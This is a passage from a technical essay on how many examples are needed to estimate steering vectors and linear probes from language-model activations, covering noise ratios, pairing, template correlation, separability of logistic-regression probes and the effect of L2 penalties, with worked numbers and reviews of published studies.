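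The earlier illustration with 4,096 equally noisy coordinates has r = 328, so a cosine of 0.95 requires about 3,030 examples per class. If only 400 coordinates varied, r would fall to 32 and about 300 examples per class would be enough, although p would still be 4,096. Doubling the number of dimensions doesn't increase the number of examples required if the ratio of total variance to squared signal stays the same.

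Rescaling every coordinate to unit variance doesn't make the number of examples needed proportional to the dimension p. The total variance of the rescaled data grows in proportion to p, but the squared length of the mean is also a sum over p coordinates. If the concept affects the added coordinates as strongly as the old ones, the ratio r stays the same. If it affects only a few coordinates, rescaling gives the others more weight than they had, and r can rise.

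The value of r therefore depends on the concept, data, model, layer and scaling. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the layer and the rescaling of features changed how much their concept vectors varied at a given sample size. They advise recalibrating any chosen number of examples for a new architecture or layer.

### Pairing and shared variance

Pairing is often the cheapest way to lower r. Let each class have total variance V, and let q be the share of it that a positive example has in common with its negative partner, such as the effect of the question's topic. The shared part cancels in the subtraction, so the variance of a pair difference is

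T = 2V(1 − q)

compared with 2V for unrelated examples. If q is 0.9 and unpaired data would have r = 100, paired data have r = 10. For a cosine of 0.95, the researcher then needs 93 pairs, or 186 texts, instead of 926 texts in each class.

Shuffling the partners afterwards would leave the vector unchanged but inflate the noise estimate. The topics would no longer cancel in the individual differences, so T̂ would rise to about 2V, and the pilot calculation would overestimate the number of pairs needed in the example above by a factor of ten. The pilot calculation should therefore use the original pairs.

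### When one class is small

Matched partners don't always exist. With unpaired classes of n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, the squared length of the noise is

T₊/n₊ + T₋/n₋

where T₊ and T₋ are the total variances of the two classes. Extra examples in one class reduce only that class's term. If the two variances are equal, 50 positives and 500 negatives are worth as much as 91 examples in each class. With 50 positives and unlimited negatives, the equivalent is 100 in each class. All those additional negatives therefore do no more than double the value of the original 50 and 50.

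Classes this unequal are common when researchers look for a behaviour in text that the model has already generated. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) describes a common fallback for cases without matched counterexamples: subtracting the mean of the full dataset from the mean of the examples that show the behaviour. Including those examples in the full dataset does not change the vector's direction. If a fraction π of the dataset shows the behaviour, the vector is (1 − π) times the difference between the mean of the examples with the behaviour and the mean of the rest. With 50 positive examples among 1,000, the estimate is only about as precise as one from 95 examples per class.

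Wenkmann and Garreau studied an extreme form of this situation. Concept examples take effort to label (a typical concept in the image collection they use has about 50), while random reference examples take almost none. They therefore hold the concept examples fixed and let the number of random ones, N, grow without limit. For logistic regression with an L2 penalty, they prove that √N(β_N − β_∞) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero, where β_N is the fitted weight vector and β_∞ is its limit. The 1/N decline in variance mentioned earlier comes from this result and applies only once N is large. They assume that the random examples surround the concept's mean and that the weight vector converges to a limit. For the difference of means, the summed variance is exactly the total variance of the random examples divided by N, at every N.

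They tested this on images, tables, text, and models that combine images with text. For each N between 10 and 300, they computed 50 vectors, each from a new random sample, measured the variance across the 50, and repeated the procedure ten times. They then fitted the curve a/N + b, where b is the part of the variance that does not shrink as N grows. In one layer of a sentiment classifier, the fit for the difference of means was 2.42/N, with b practically zero. For logistic regression in the same layer, it was 4.02/N + 0.121, so about nine tenths of the fitted variance at N = 300 came from b. The theorem describes large N, and 300 was evidently not large enough for the variance of logistic regression in this layer to fall as 1/N.

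On the tabular data, the difference of means had the lowest variance for any given amount of computing time. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend it for anyone who needs a stable vector, and they cite an earlier measurement in which it ran about 46 times faster than logistic regression. The ranking is plausible, but summed variance depends on vector length, so it doesn't directly compare how stable the directions are.

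The larger qualification is that the concept examples are fixed, so their noise enters all 50 vectors in the same way and doesn't appear as variation between them. Suppose there are 50 concept examples and each class has a total variance of 50 times the squared signal, which gives r = 100. The signal-plus-noise model then predicts the following.

| Random examples, N | Cosine between two runs | Cosine with the true difference |
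|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 300 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With unlimited random examples, the runs agree perfectly, but half of the vector's squared length is still noise, which only more concept examples can remove. In an appendix, Wenkmann and Garreau vary the number of concept examples instead and find that the vectors again become more stable as it grows, in all four kinds of data. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly.

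A score computed from a vector can also remain noisy when the vector itself is stable. The common score for a concept's influence on a classifier is the fraction of inputs for which a small step along the vector raises a class's output. In most of Wenkmann and Garreau's settings, the score's variance stopped falling with more examples while the vector's variance continued to fall. They attribute this to inputs on which the step has almost no effect, so the sign of the effect is nearly random however precise the vector is. They recommend dividing the random examples among several runs and averaging the results when estimating such a score, but using all the examples in one run when estimating the vector.

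### Examples from the same template

The sample-size formula counts independent pairs, and pairs from one template are not independent. Let ρ be the share of the total variance that lies between templates, which is also the correlation between the noise in two pairs from the same template. With m pairs per template, n pairs are worth

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, 500 pairs from 10 templates are worth only about 46. Writing more pairs for the same ten templates would barely help, because their value can never exceed 10/0.2 = 50. The same 500 pairs spread over 100 templates would be worth 278.

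A pilot can measure ρ together with r if some templates contribute at least two pairs. The researcher computes the dot products between all the pair differences and takes three averages:

- A₀, the average dot product of each difference with itself, which estimates ‖δ‖² + T
- A₁, the average between different pairs from the same template, which estimates ‖δ‖² + ρT
- A₂, the average between pairs from different templates, which estimates ‖δ‖²

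Then r is (A₀ − A₂)/A₂ and ρ is (A₁ − A₂)/(A₀ − A₂). If the averages are 31, 7 and 1, r is 30 and ρ is 0.2. Reaching a cosine of 0.95 then requires 278 independent pairs, one from each of 278 templates, or about 78 templates with ten pairs each. Ten templates can't reach 0.95, since even unlimited pairs from them would give a cosine of about 0.79. A pilot of 25 templates with two pairs each is therefore more informative than one of five templates with ten pairs each.

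The best number of pairs per template is √(C(1 − ρ)/ρ), a standard result from survey sampling, where C is the work needed to create a new template divided by the work needed to add one more pair to an existing template. If ρ is 0.2, the best number is ten when a new template takes 25 times as much work as another pair, and two when they take the same amount.

This kind of dependence is easy to overlook when a dataset combines a few prompts with many questions. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built directions for 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour they wrote five prompts that encourage it and five that encourage the opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined every prompt with 20 questions to get 200 examples. The questions can appear in both classes, so much of their effect should cancel, but the effect of the prompts' wording doesn't.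 Bas and Novak don't report the correlation between examples that share a prompt. If the prompts accounted for 20% of the variance within each class, the 100 examples per class would estimate the class mean about as precisely as 21 independent examples, and asking more questions with the same five prompts could never raise that number above 25.

Sets of questions without explicit templates can have the same problem. If a language model writes the examples and reuses a few scenarios, the near-duplicates act as templates. Grouping the near-duplicates before computing the three averages keeps the estimate of r from being too optimistic.

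### Braun's convergence experiment

The most direct evidence on sample size in real data comes from Braun's thesis, written in 2025 and posted in 2026. It covers 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat, using activations from layer 13. For each behaviour, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs, then computed vectors from random subsets of 15, 30 and so on up to 150 pairs, with 25 trials at each size. Braun then measured the cosine between each subset's vector and the reference. For most behaviours, the mean cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 pairs and 0.95 at 150. Braun concluded that about 150 pairs are enough for most behaviours.

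Because the subsets came from inside the reference set, these cosines are too high, and even pure noise would give 0.45 for 100 pairs and 0.55 for 150. The formula for nested samples removes the effect of the overlap. A cosine of 0.9 between 100 pairs and the 500 that include them means

0.9² = (1 + r/500)/(1 + r/100)

which gives r ≈ 31. Two disjoint sets of 100 pairs would then have a cosine of about 0.76 with each other, and each would have about 0.87 with the true mean. The same calculation for 0.95 at 150 pairs gives r ≈ 24, with 0.86 between disjoint sets and 0.93 with the true mean.

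The two values of r differ because both thresholds are levels that most behaviours exceeded, rather than levels measured for a particular behaviour. They are best read as rough upper limits for most behaviours, and the slower behaviours have a larger r. With r between 24 and 31, reaching a cosine of 0.95 with the true mean takes 225 to 288 pairs. Braun's default of 250 is therefore reasonable for that target, while 150 is somewhat too few. The error bars are not enough to confirm this, because all 25 trials drew on the same 500 pairs and so cannot show how the results would differ with another 500.

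When Braun repeated the experiment with subsets of 10 to 100 pairs, convergence was generally faster for the behaviours that were easiest to steer. Braun measured steerability as the slope of the model's preference for the matching answer against the steering multiplier. In a separate analysis, Braun found that behaviours are also easier to steer when their individual pair differences lie closer to their mean. The spread of the pair differences determines how fast their mean converges, so both findings reflect r and should count as one piece of evidence.

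Braun measured steerability with vectors from 250 pairs. At that size, the estimated vector has a cosine of 0.94 with the true mean when r = 31 and 0.85 when r = 100. This difference of about 0.1 is too small to explain why some behaviours respond strongly to steering and others hardly respond, so noise in the vectors is probably not the main reason that behaviours resist it. A large r more likely means that different questions evoke the behaviour in different ways, so that no single vector fits all of them. Using more pairs would make the estimate of the average more precise, but it wouldn't make the average fit individual questions better.

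In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found a similar relationship across six models and 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared length of the mean difference divided by the sum of the two classes' total variances, which is the inverse of the noise ratio for unpaired data. It correlated with steerability at 0.69 to 0.82 in the individual models. With the models pooled, the correlation was 0.74 after controlling for either the dataset or the layer.

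They also built synthetic activations with a known concept direction, where the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and true directions. The sample-size formula predicts a strong correlation, since at a fixed n the cosine depends only on r. The correlation with steerability in real models is harder to interpret, because greater vector length raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, if the vectors are not rescaled, also moves the activations further at each multiplier. In Braun's data, the more steerable behaviours had longer pair differences, so part of the correlation may come from the vector's length rather than the consistency of the examples.

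The ratio ignores pairing, so a researcher who inverts it to get r for planning may collect far more pairs than necessary. It also uses the length of the mean without subtracting the noise, which makes it too high by up to 1/n. With a few hundred pairs, this error is negligible at r = 10 but substantial when r is in the hundreds.

### Sample size and steering performance

Many researchers don't examine the geometry and instead test when more examples stop improving steering. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, did this with the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, using the same family of multiple-choice questions as Braun. Vectors from 20% of the training data, or 160 samples, performed almost identically to vectors from all of it. They also ran a finer test with sample sizes from the Fibonacci sequence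 (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on). The paper says in one place that diminishing returns began at around 80 samples and in another at around 100. The difference means little because the sizes tested in that range were far apart, with none between 55 and 89.

Other studies report similarly early plateaus. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) steers reasoning models that often fail to finish their answers after many of their weights are removed. In one 7-billion-parameter model with 60% of its weights removed, steering raised the share of completed answers on a coding benchmark from 34.2% to between 52.9% and 57.6%, and 50 samples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set. In *Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), using only a quarter of the data for the steering vectors left most benchmark scores unchanged to the last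 reported digit. That comparison doesn't include unsteered scores, so a quarter of the data could be enough, or the vectors could have little effect on these benchmarks.

Performance can plateau before the direction has converged. With r = 31, the estimated direction's cosine with the true mean rises from 0.85 at 80 pairs to 0.92 at 160 and 0.98 at 800. If every vector had the same length, moving from 160 to 800 pairs would increase the push along the concept by only 7%. Hao and colleagues averaged their curves over all behaviours, and the peak effects of individual behaviours had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. A change of a few percent would be hard to see in such an average, and so would a single behaviour that needed far more data than the rest. About 100 pairs may well be enough for steering many behaviours, but they would be a poor basis for claiming that a direction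 differs between two models.

More data of the same kind also did not help where the vectors failed for other reasons. Hao and colleagues found no clear steering effect in either model on a separate set of 540 questions written to resemble realistic user requests, even though the vectors worked on multiple-choice questions. The sample-size formula covers only the distance between the estimate and the mean of the training distribution.

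### Why small samples give longer vectors

Bas and Novak tried steering coefficients from 1 to 10 at each sample size. Vectors from small datasets worked best at low coefficients. With larger datasets, trait expression kept rising as the coefficient increased, and the text broke down at higher coefficients than it did with small datasets. They plot this for one persona, "Vegan". The raw difference between positive and negative activations shrank as the sample grew, even though steering improved. They link this to regression to the mean and conclude that stability matters more than the size of the vector.

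The signal-plus-noise model predicts this shrinkage even if the concept doesn't change. The squared length of the difference of means is about ‖δ‖²(1 + r/n), so a small sample gives a longer vector, and the extra length is noise. In the table below, r is 100 and the true difference of means, δ, has length 1. For the last column, suppose the text breaks down once the total movement exceeds 20 units.

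| Pairs, or examples per class | Length of the vector | Concept movement at coefficient 5 | Unrelated movement at coefficient 5 | Largest usable coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 5 | 15.8 | 6.0 |
| 50 | 1.7 | 5 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 200 | 1.2 | 5 | 3.5 | 16.3 |
| Unlimited | 1.0 | 5 | 0 | 20.0 |

At a fixed coefficient, all these vectors move the activation equally far along the concept on average, but those from smaller samples add more unrelated movement. This fits the pattern that Bas and Novak observed. Vectors from larger samples can take a higher coefficient partly because they are shorter, so the same coefficient moves the activation less far. The rest of the increase is a real gain, because more of the movement is along the concept. Within the limit of 20 units, the vector from 200 pairs can move the activation 16.3 units along the concept, and the vector from ten pairs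 only 6.0.

The formula may also help explain why the length of the raw difference vector had almost no correlation with steering performance (−0.045) across Bas and Novak's 50 behaviours. The vector can be long because the concept is strong or because the examples are noisy. Bhattarai and Alhanai's signal-to-noise ratio divides the squared length by the variance, which may be one reason it did correlate with steerability. But the two studies also measured success differently. Bas and Novak had a language model score free-form answers, while Bhattarai and Alhanai measured how steeply the preference between two fixed options changed.

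Side effects at a fixed coefficient also shrink as samples are added, mostly over the first five. Hao and colleagues steered at a strength of +2 and measured the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a vector from one sample lowered the score by 30.7%, from two samples by 8.9%, and from three by 4.8%. From five samples onward, the score was 2 to 4% above the baseline. In the larger model, the drop shrank from 60.0% with one sample to 17.3% with three and 9.0% with five, then stayed between 7.4 and 13.8% with no clear trend. Unrelated movement falls as 1/√n, so it shrinks by more than half between one sample and five, which fits the steep early improvement.

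Hao and colleagues also attribute the improvement to noise averaging out, but their test can't separate the effect of the noise's direction from the effect of its size. The vector from a single sample is less accurate and several times as long, and any vector of that length might damage the model. Adding random vectors of the same lengths would show how much of the damage comes from length alone.

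Using a fixed coefficient therefore doesn't give a fair comparison between sample sizes. Rescaling every vector to the same length removes the difference in total movement, but vectors from small samples then push less far along the concept, because that distance is proportional to their cosine with the true mean. It is fairer to vary the strength separately for each sample size and compare how much of the target behaviour each vector can produce at the same level of side effects.

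The choice of steering strength also affects benchmarks. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compare 23 methods, including the difference of means, with a full training set of 72 contrast pairs per concept. They measure sample efficiency by dividing the improvement from a reduced set by the improvement from the full set. They choose one strength for each method using vectors from the full set, and keep it when they reduce the data. A low score may therefore mean that the method needs more examples, or that vectors from fewer examples need a different strength. Choosing the strength again for each sample size, on prompts outside the test set, would separate these two explanations.

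## Why logistic regression can fit noise perfectly

The number of dimensions affects logistic regression directly, whereas it affects the difference of means only through the total variance. A logistic regression probe is a hyperplane between two classes, and each added dimension gives another way to tilt it until every training example is on the correct side, even if the activations barely vary in that dimension.

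### Counting the labellings

A perfect fit requires weights w and an intercept b with w·xᵢ + b positive for every positive example and negative for every negative one. Solving the equations w·xᵢ + b = yᵢ, where yᵢ is +1 or −1, achieves this. There are p + 1 unknowns (p weights and the intercept), so p + 1 points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) have a solution for every set of labels. A researcher who labels up to p + 1 activations by coin toss will therefore still get 100% training accuracy. With 250 pairs in Llama 2 7B Chat, there are 500 equations and 4,097 unknowns, so a perfect score is certain whatever the labels are, unless the same activation occurs twice with opposite labels, for instance because a text was duplicated.

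In 1965 Thomas Cover counted what happens with more points. For n points in general position, the fraction of the 2ⁿ labellings that a hyperplane can separate is

2^(1−n) · Σⱼ C(n − 1, j), summed over j from 0 to p

where C(n − 1, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n − 1. This is also the probability of getting at most p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For the four corners of a square, it gives 14 of the 16 labellings. The two failures are the ones that put diagonally opposite corners in the same class.

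A hyperplane can separate exactly half of all possible labelings when n = 2(p + 1), which is 8,194 examples for p = 4,096. The fraction drops sharply around that point, from 98.5% with 8,000 examples to 1.2% with 8,400.

Uneven variances in the activations do not prevent a probe from fitting noise. Any invertible stretching or rotation of the activations leaves separability unchanged, because the weights can undo it. Cover's formula therefore uses the full dimension of the activations, not the effective dimension. But if the activations vary mostly in 50 directions, a probe can fit 500 random labels only by putting large weights on directions with little variance. Steering then adds those weights to the activations in full.

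### What real signal changes

Cover's result applies to labels unrelated to the activations. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, extended it to labels that follow a logistic model. The maximum-likelihood estimate is the set of weights that minimises the unpenalised logistic loss. It exists only if the classes overlap, meaning that every hyperplane leaves at least one example on the wrong side. For Gaussian activations and large n and p, Candès and Sur found that the estimate almost always exists when p/n is below a certain threshold and almost never exists when p/n is above it.

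With balanced classes the threshold is

h(γ) = min over t of E[max(tV − Z, 0)²]

Here γ is the standard deviation of the true log-odds, X and Z are independent standard normal variables, and V is X times a label that is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−γX)). Without signal, γ is 0 and h is 1/2, as in Cover's result. The table gives the threshold for several cases. The values for balanced labels with signal come from evaluating the formula numerically.

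| Labels | Accuracy of the true direction | Threshold for p/n | Separable up to about (p = 4,096) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced | 50% | 0.50 | 8,200 examples |
| Balanced, moderate signal | 78% | 0.35 | 11,900 examples |
| Balanced, strong signal | 90% | 0.17 | 24,000 examples |
| Random, 90% in one class | no signal | 0.255 | 16,100 examples |

Signal makes separation easier because the true direction already puts most examples on the correct side, so the other dimensions only need to correct the rest. If that direction is 90% accurate, the classes remain perfectly separable up to about 24,000 examples. Unequal classes are also easier to separate. When a behaviour appears in one text out of ten, a probe can perfectly fit random labels on about twice as many examples as it could with balanced classes.

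In simulations with 4,000 examples and 50 datasets per setting, Candès and Sur found the same abrupt change. With 90% of the labels in one class, the estimate existed in every dataset with p/n below 0.24 and in none with p/n above 0.28. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimate* (2019) proves a similar threshold for a wider family of distributions and classifiers. Real activations may not follow any of these distributions, so when n is larger than p + 1 the table is only a guide, but a researcher can test separability directly with a linear program. The program maximizes the sum of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) while requiring every term to be at least zero and every weight to lie between −1 and 1. If the maximum is above zero, the unpenalized estimate does not exist.

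### A loss without a minimum

Suppose that w separates the training examples, with the intercept left out for simplicity. Every product yᵢ(w·xᵢ) is then positive. Multiplying w by a number c multiplies all these products by c, and the loss

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−c·yᵢ(w·xᵢ)))

falls toward zero as c grows. It never reaches zero, so for any separating vector there is a longer one with a lower loss. Statisticians say that the estimate does not exist when at least one of its components is infinite, a definition that *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) states explicitly. Any positive L2 penalty restores a finite minimum.

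The four-example case from the beginning, where both positives happened to lie high and both negatives low, shows why a loss near zero is weak evidence that a direction is correct. With a weight vector of length 10, the loss is about 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the correct direction (1, 0) and about 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the noisy direction (1, 2). Both losses go to zero as the vectors grow, but the noisy direction's loss falls faster because that direction leaves a wider gap between the classes.

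### How arbitrary is the direction?

With more dimensions than examples, infinitely many directions separate the training data, but gradient descent converges to a particular one. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that when unpenalized logistic regression is trained this way on separable data, its weights grow without limit while their direction converges to the maximum-margin direction, the normal of the hyperplane farthest from the nearest examples.

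The reason is visible in the update rule. Each step of gradient descent adds a multiple of

Σᵢ sᵢ yᵢ xᵢ

to the weights, where sᵢ is the probability that the current probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. If the weights start at zero, every sᵢ is 1/2. With balanced classes the sum is then proportional to the difference of means, so the probe's direction after one step is exactly the difference of means. In the four-example case it is (2, 5). As training continues, sᵢ shrinks exponentially for examples far from the boundary, and soon only the nearest ones contribute. The direction moves from (2, 5) toward (1, 2), which depends only on the nearest example in each class. These nearest examples are the support vectors.

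This also means that the weights remain a linear combination of the training activations. If a probe starts at zero and trains on 500 examples, its weights stay within the span of those activations, which has at most 500 dimensions. Its direction is therefore much less arbitrary than the set of separating hyperplanes suggests, although it still depends on which examples happened to be sampled.

The direction approaches the maximum-margin direction very slowly. Vardi explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) that the distance between them generally shrinks in proportion to 1/log T, where T is the number of iterations. Going from a thousand iterations to a million only halves the distance, and halving it again takes a trillion. Nacson, Lee and colleagues proved a much faster rate, log T/√T, in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018), for a closely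 related loss with step sizes that grow as the gradients vanish. Two researchers with the same data and loss can therefore get different directions because one used larger steps or stopped later.

Solvers usually stop when the gradient falls below a tolerance. On separable data the gradient shrinks along with the loss, so a solver can report convergence even though the loss has no minimum. The weights also depend on the algorithm. Adam, a common optimizer that adapts the step size of each weight separately, can produce quite different weights from ordinary gradient descent on the same data.

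Stopping early can be acceptable. Vardi describes a proof that, long before a predictor reaches the maximum-margin direction, its margin on most of the training data can be large enough for it to classify new examples well. But even if a stopping rule is good enough for classification, the direction may still depend on an undocumented setting.

### When every example is a support vector

The start and end of this path can be close together. If every training example is a support vector, they all lie at the same distance from the boundary, and the maximum-margin direction depends on all of them. In *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2020) worked out when this happens for a classifier without an intercept.

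Let K be the n × n matrix of dot products between training examples, and let β = K⁻¹y, where y is the vector of labels. Every example is a support vector exactly when each βᵢ has the same sign as its label. The maximum-margin direction is then Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ, which is the shortest vector w that satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every example. If the examples have about the same length and are nearly orthogonal, K is close to a multiple of the identity matrix. The βᵢ then have nearly the same size, and the direction is close to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For balanced classes, this is the direction of the difference of means.

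Every training example becomes a support vector with high probability when the effective dimension is much larger than the number of examples, n, and the ratio of the total variance to the largest variance in any one direction is much larger than n log n. Having many features is not enough. Hsu and colleagues reproduce an example from earlier work with two training sets, each with 32 examples and 32,769 features. In the first, the effective dimension was 108 and the variance ratio was 22, and all 32 examples were support vectors. In the second, the values were 3.2 and 2.2, and only 18 examples were support vectors.

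In the most favourable case, where all coordinates are independent and equally noisy, later work that Hsu and colleagues cite places the transition near p = 2n log n, or about 350 examples for p = 4,096. With 500 examples, an older formula still predicts that about 99.5% are support vectors, so the probe would remain fairly close to an average. If the effective dimension were 50, the probe would not stay that close, because the variance ratio can't exceed the effective dimension and both would be far below the number of examples.

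A probe with a high share of support vectors can still classify well. Older theory guaranteed good accuracy on new data only when support vectors were few, but *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) shows that a classifier can achieve it even when every example is a support vector.

### Perfect separation of 148 visual concepts

A perfect training score can mean little. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained logistic-regression probes without regularization on activations from ResNet50, an image classifier. They used 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, and for each they used 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. All 148 concepts were perfectly separable. With 100 examples and far more dimensions, this had to happen, and it would almost certainly have happened with shuffled labels too.

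The probes averaged 81% accuracy on 200 new images per concept, so they had learned something that generalizes. To test whether it was the concept, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly labelled as containing the object. They then trained a second probe to distinguish these false positives from the original negatives. None of its training images contained the object, but it detected the object in new images with 74% accuracy. Much of what the ordinary probes had learned was therefore probably context, such as roads for cars.

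The two probes had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the probes for "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues treat this as further evidence that both rely on the same context. The cosine is weaker evidence than the accuracy, because both probes used the same 50 negative images. Sharing negatives could alone produce a cosine of about 0.5, as with the emotion directions that shared a neutral mean. Using the first probe to select the second probe's positives also carries over some of the first probe's noise.

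Replacing the backgrounds of the test images lowered accuracy from 83% to 55% for logistic regression and from 80% to 54% for the difference of means, where chance is 50%. Some of the drop may be because the edited images look unnatural. Still, both estimators fell nearly to chance, so context is a problem for the difference of means as well as for logistic regression.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also varied the number of training images from 10 to 250 per class. Logistic regression became more accurate on new images as the training set grew, while the difference of means did well with few images but did not improve. The two directions were almost identical with 10 training examples and clearly different with 50. The theory of support vectors predicts this pattern, since a small sample can satisfy conditions that a larger one violates. However, the researchers did not report the effective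 dimension of the activations, so this explanation is untested.

### A failed probe may only lack data

Fitting noise can also hide information that is present. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) examined whether Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, holds information about a path it decided not to take. The model read descriptions of small graphs, called worlds, and chose between two actions. Before drawing conclusions about the rejected path, Sion needed to know whether the probe could pass a simpler test, or positive control, by identifying the first state on the path the model chose.

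The control, which used activations of 5,376 dimensions, was correct 39.4% of the time with about 218 training worlds, 62.1% with 421 and 75.2% with 852. It picked one label from twelve candidates, so chance is 8.3%, and these accuracies are not comparable with those of a two-class probe, where chance is 50%. The probe used a product of two low-rank matrices to score how well the model's activation matched a vector for each candidate, whereas a two-class logistic regression has a single weight vector. The results show how a probe in a high-dimensional space can depend on sample size, but they don't give a sample size for estimating a concept direction.

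Sion required a control on the chosen path to reach 80% before treating a failure on the rejected path as informative. The first attempt used a layer chosen by another criterion and reached only 39.9%. Sion then added data, used the control to select the layer, and measured 88.6% on new graphs. The first result alone might have suggested that the model barely represented the path it had chosen.

More data does not always fix a failing probe. An earlier version of the probe scored near chance despite 2,625 training worlds, because it represented each candidate by a fixed vector that did not depend on the graph. When Sion instead used activations from the places where the candidates appeared in the text, accuracy for the first state on the chosen path rose to about 96%. The probe still identified the continuation of the rejected path only 52.1% of the time in the main comparison, where chance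 was 50%. This result is more informative than the first failure because the probe had already passed its positive control, but it applies only to this kind of probe.

A learning curve is an easy way to check whether too little data is limiting accuracy. If held-out accuracy is still rising at the largest sample, a low score is weak evidence about what the model represents.

### Noise fades with more data, but rotation does not

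A probe and a difference of means can also disagree because of the tilt that Marks and Tegmark describe, which is unrelated to sample size. In a numerical version of their example, more data does not remove the tilt.

Suppose the truth direction is (1, 0) and the class means are at +1 and −1 along it. A second feature varies along a line 60 degrees from the truth direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in both classes, and every direction has additional noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. With unlimited data, logistic regression converges to a direction proportional to (0.80, −0.35), whose cosine with the truth direction is 0.92. More examples bring the probe closer to this direction, but they don't remove the gap between it and the truth direction. The difference of means converges to the truth direction, (1, 0).

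Rotation and noise-fitting probably both affect the experiments of Marks and Tegmark. One of their datasets has 1,980 statements comparing two numbers, and they trained on 80% of them, or 1,584. LLaMA-2-13B has 5,120 dimensions, so a probe could fit any labelling of these training statements. Logistic regression's weaker steering effect in that model may come from rotation, noise or both. Noise-fitting alone cannot fully explain it, because the 70-billion-parameter model has even more dimensions and the two methods had similar effects there.

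Training a probe on each of two disjoint halves of the data helps to separate noise from rotation. If the two probes agree closely with each other but not with the difference of means, they have rotated away from it. If they disagree with each other, they contain noise and may also have rotated. A researcher can roughly estimate the rotation by comparing the probe with the difference of means, using the same split-half correction as for two concepts. A result near 1 suggests that noise explains the disagreement. The correction is only approximate for a probe, because its average direction can change with sample size, but it could help to settle why the two estimators differ for honesty in the Qwen model.

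### Detecting a fit to noise

A large gap between training and held-out accuracy is a clear warning of overfitting. In Sion's early experiments, several probes scored 80 to 93% on training graphs and 24 to 31% on new ones. But once the data are separable, training accuracy is always 100%, so the gap adds no information beyond held-out accuracy. A small gap doesn't prove that the direction is good either, since even a noisy direction can classify new examples well.

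Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019 that researchers train the same probe on a control task with random labels and report how much better it does on the real task. With fewer examples than dimensions, the probe will reach 100% training accuracy on the control, which shows only that it could have memorised the data. Held-out accuracy on the control should be at chance. If it is higher, related examples are probably on both sides of the split. For contrast pairs, the random labels can come from the same group-wise swaps as the sign-flip baseline. Sion's control reassigned the targets within each family of related graphs. In the final test of the early probe, the real version and the best of three such controls were each correct on 2.0% of the graph pairs, so training on the real targets did not improve accuracy over the best control.

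The norm of an unpenalized weight vector depends on when the solver stopped, so it means little unless the researcher trains to the maximum margin and rescales the weights so that the nearest example has a score of 1. The distance from the boundary to that example is then 1/‖w‖. If noise in different examples is nearly at right angles, the squared distance is about T/n for random labels and T/n + ‖δ‖²/4 for real ones, where T is the total variance within a class, n is the total number of examples and δ is the difference between the true class means. In the earlier illustration with 250 examples per class, the distance is about 2.9 for random labels and 3.8 for real ones, although both sets of labels are perfectly separable. If shuffling the labels barely changes the distance, the fit is mostly noise.

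A researcher can save the weight vector after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 solver iterations and compare the lengths and directions. When the classes overlap, both converge. When the classes are separable, the length keeps growing while the direction slowly rotates, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes. If the cosine between the saved directions is well below 1, the published direction depends partly on when the solver stopped, so the report should give the number of iterations, the optimizer and the tolerance. The researcher should also check held-out accuracy separately from held-out loss. A longer weight vector increases the loss on every misclassified held-out example, so the loss can rise while the direction is still improving.

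## Choosing the strength of the L2 penalty

Any positive L2 penalty gives a probe trained on separable data a finite solution, but the penalty's strength, λ, also affects the probe's direction. As λ increases, the direction moves from the maximum-margin direction toward the difference of means. A researcher who uses the software's default λ is therefore choosing a direction between these two without examining the choice.

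### A weighted difference of means

At the minimum of the penalized loss the gradient is zero, which gives two conditions:

λw = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢyᵢxᵢ  and  Σᵢ sᵢyᵢ = 0

As before, sᵢ is the probability that the probe assigns to the wrong label for example i. The second condition, that the positives and the negatives have the same total weight, holds because the intercept has no penalty. The probe's direction is therefore always a difference between two weighted means. The examples that the probe classifies worst get the most weight, and the penalty controls how uneven the weights are.

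With a very strong penalty, w is close to zero and the probe gives every example almost the same probability of being positive, namely the share of positives, π. Then sᵢ is 1 − π for each positive and π for each negative, and the first condition becomes

w ≈ (π(1 − π)/λ) · (μ⁺ − μ⁻)

The direction is the difference of means, and λ affects only the length of w.

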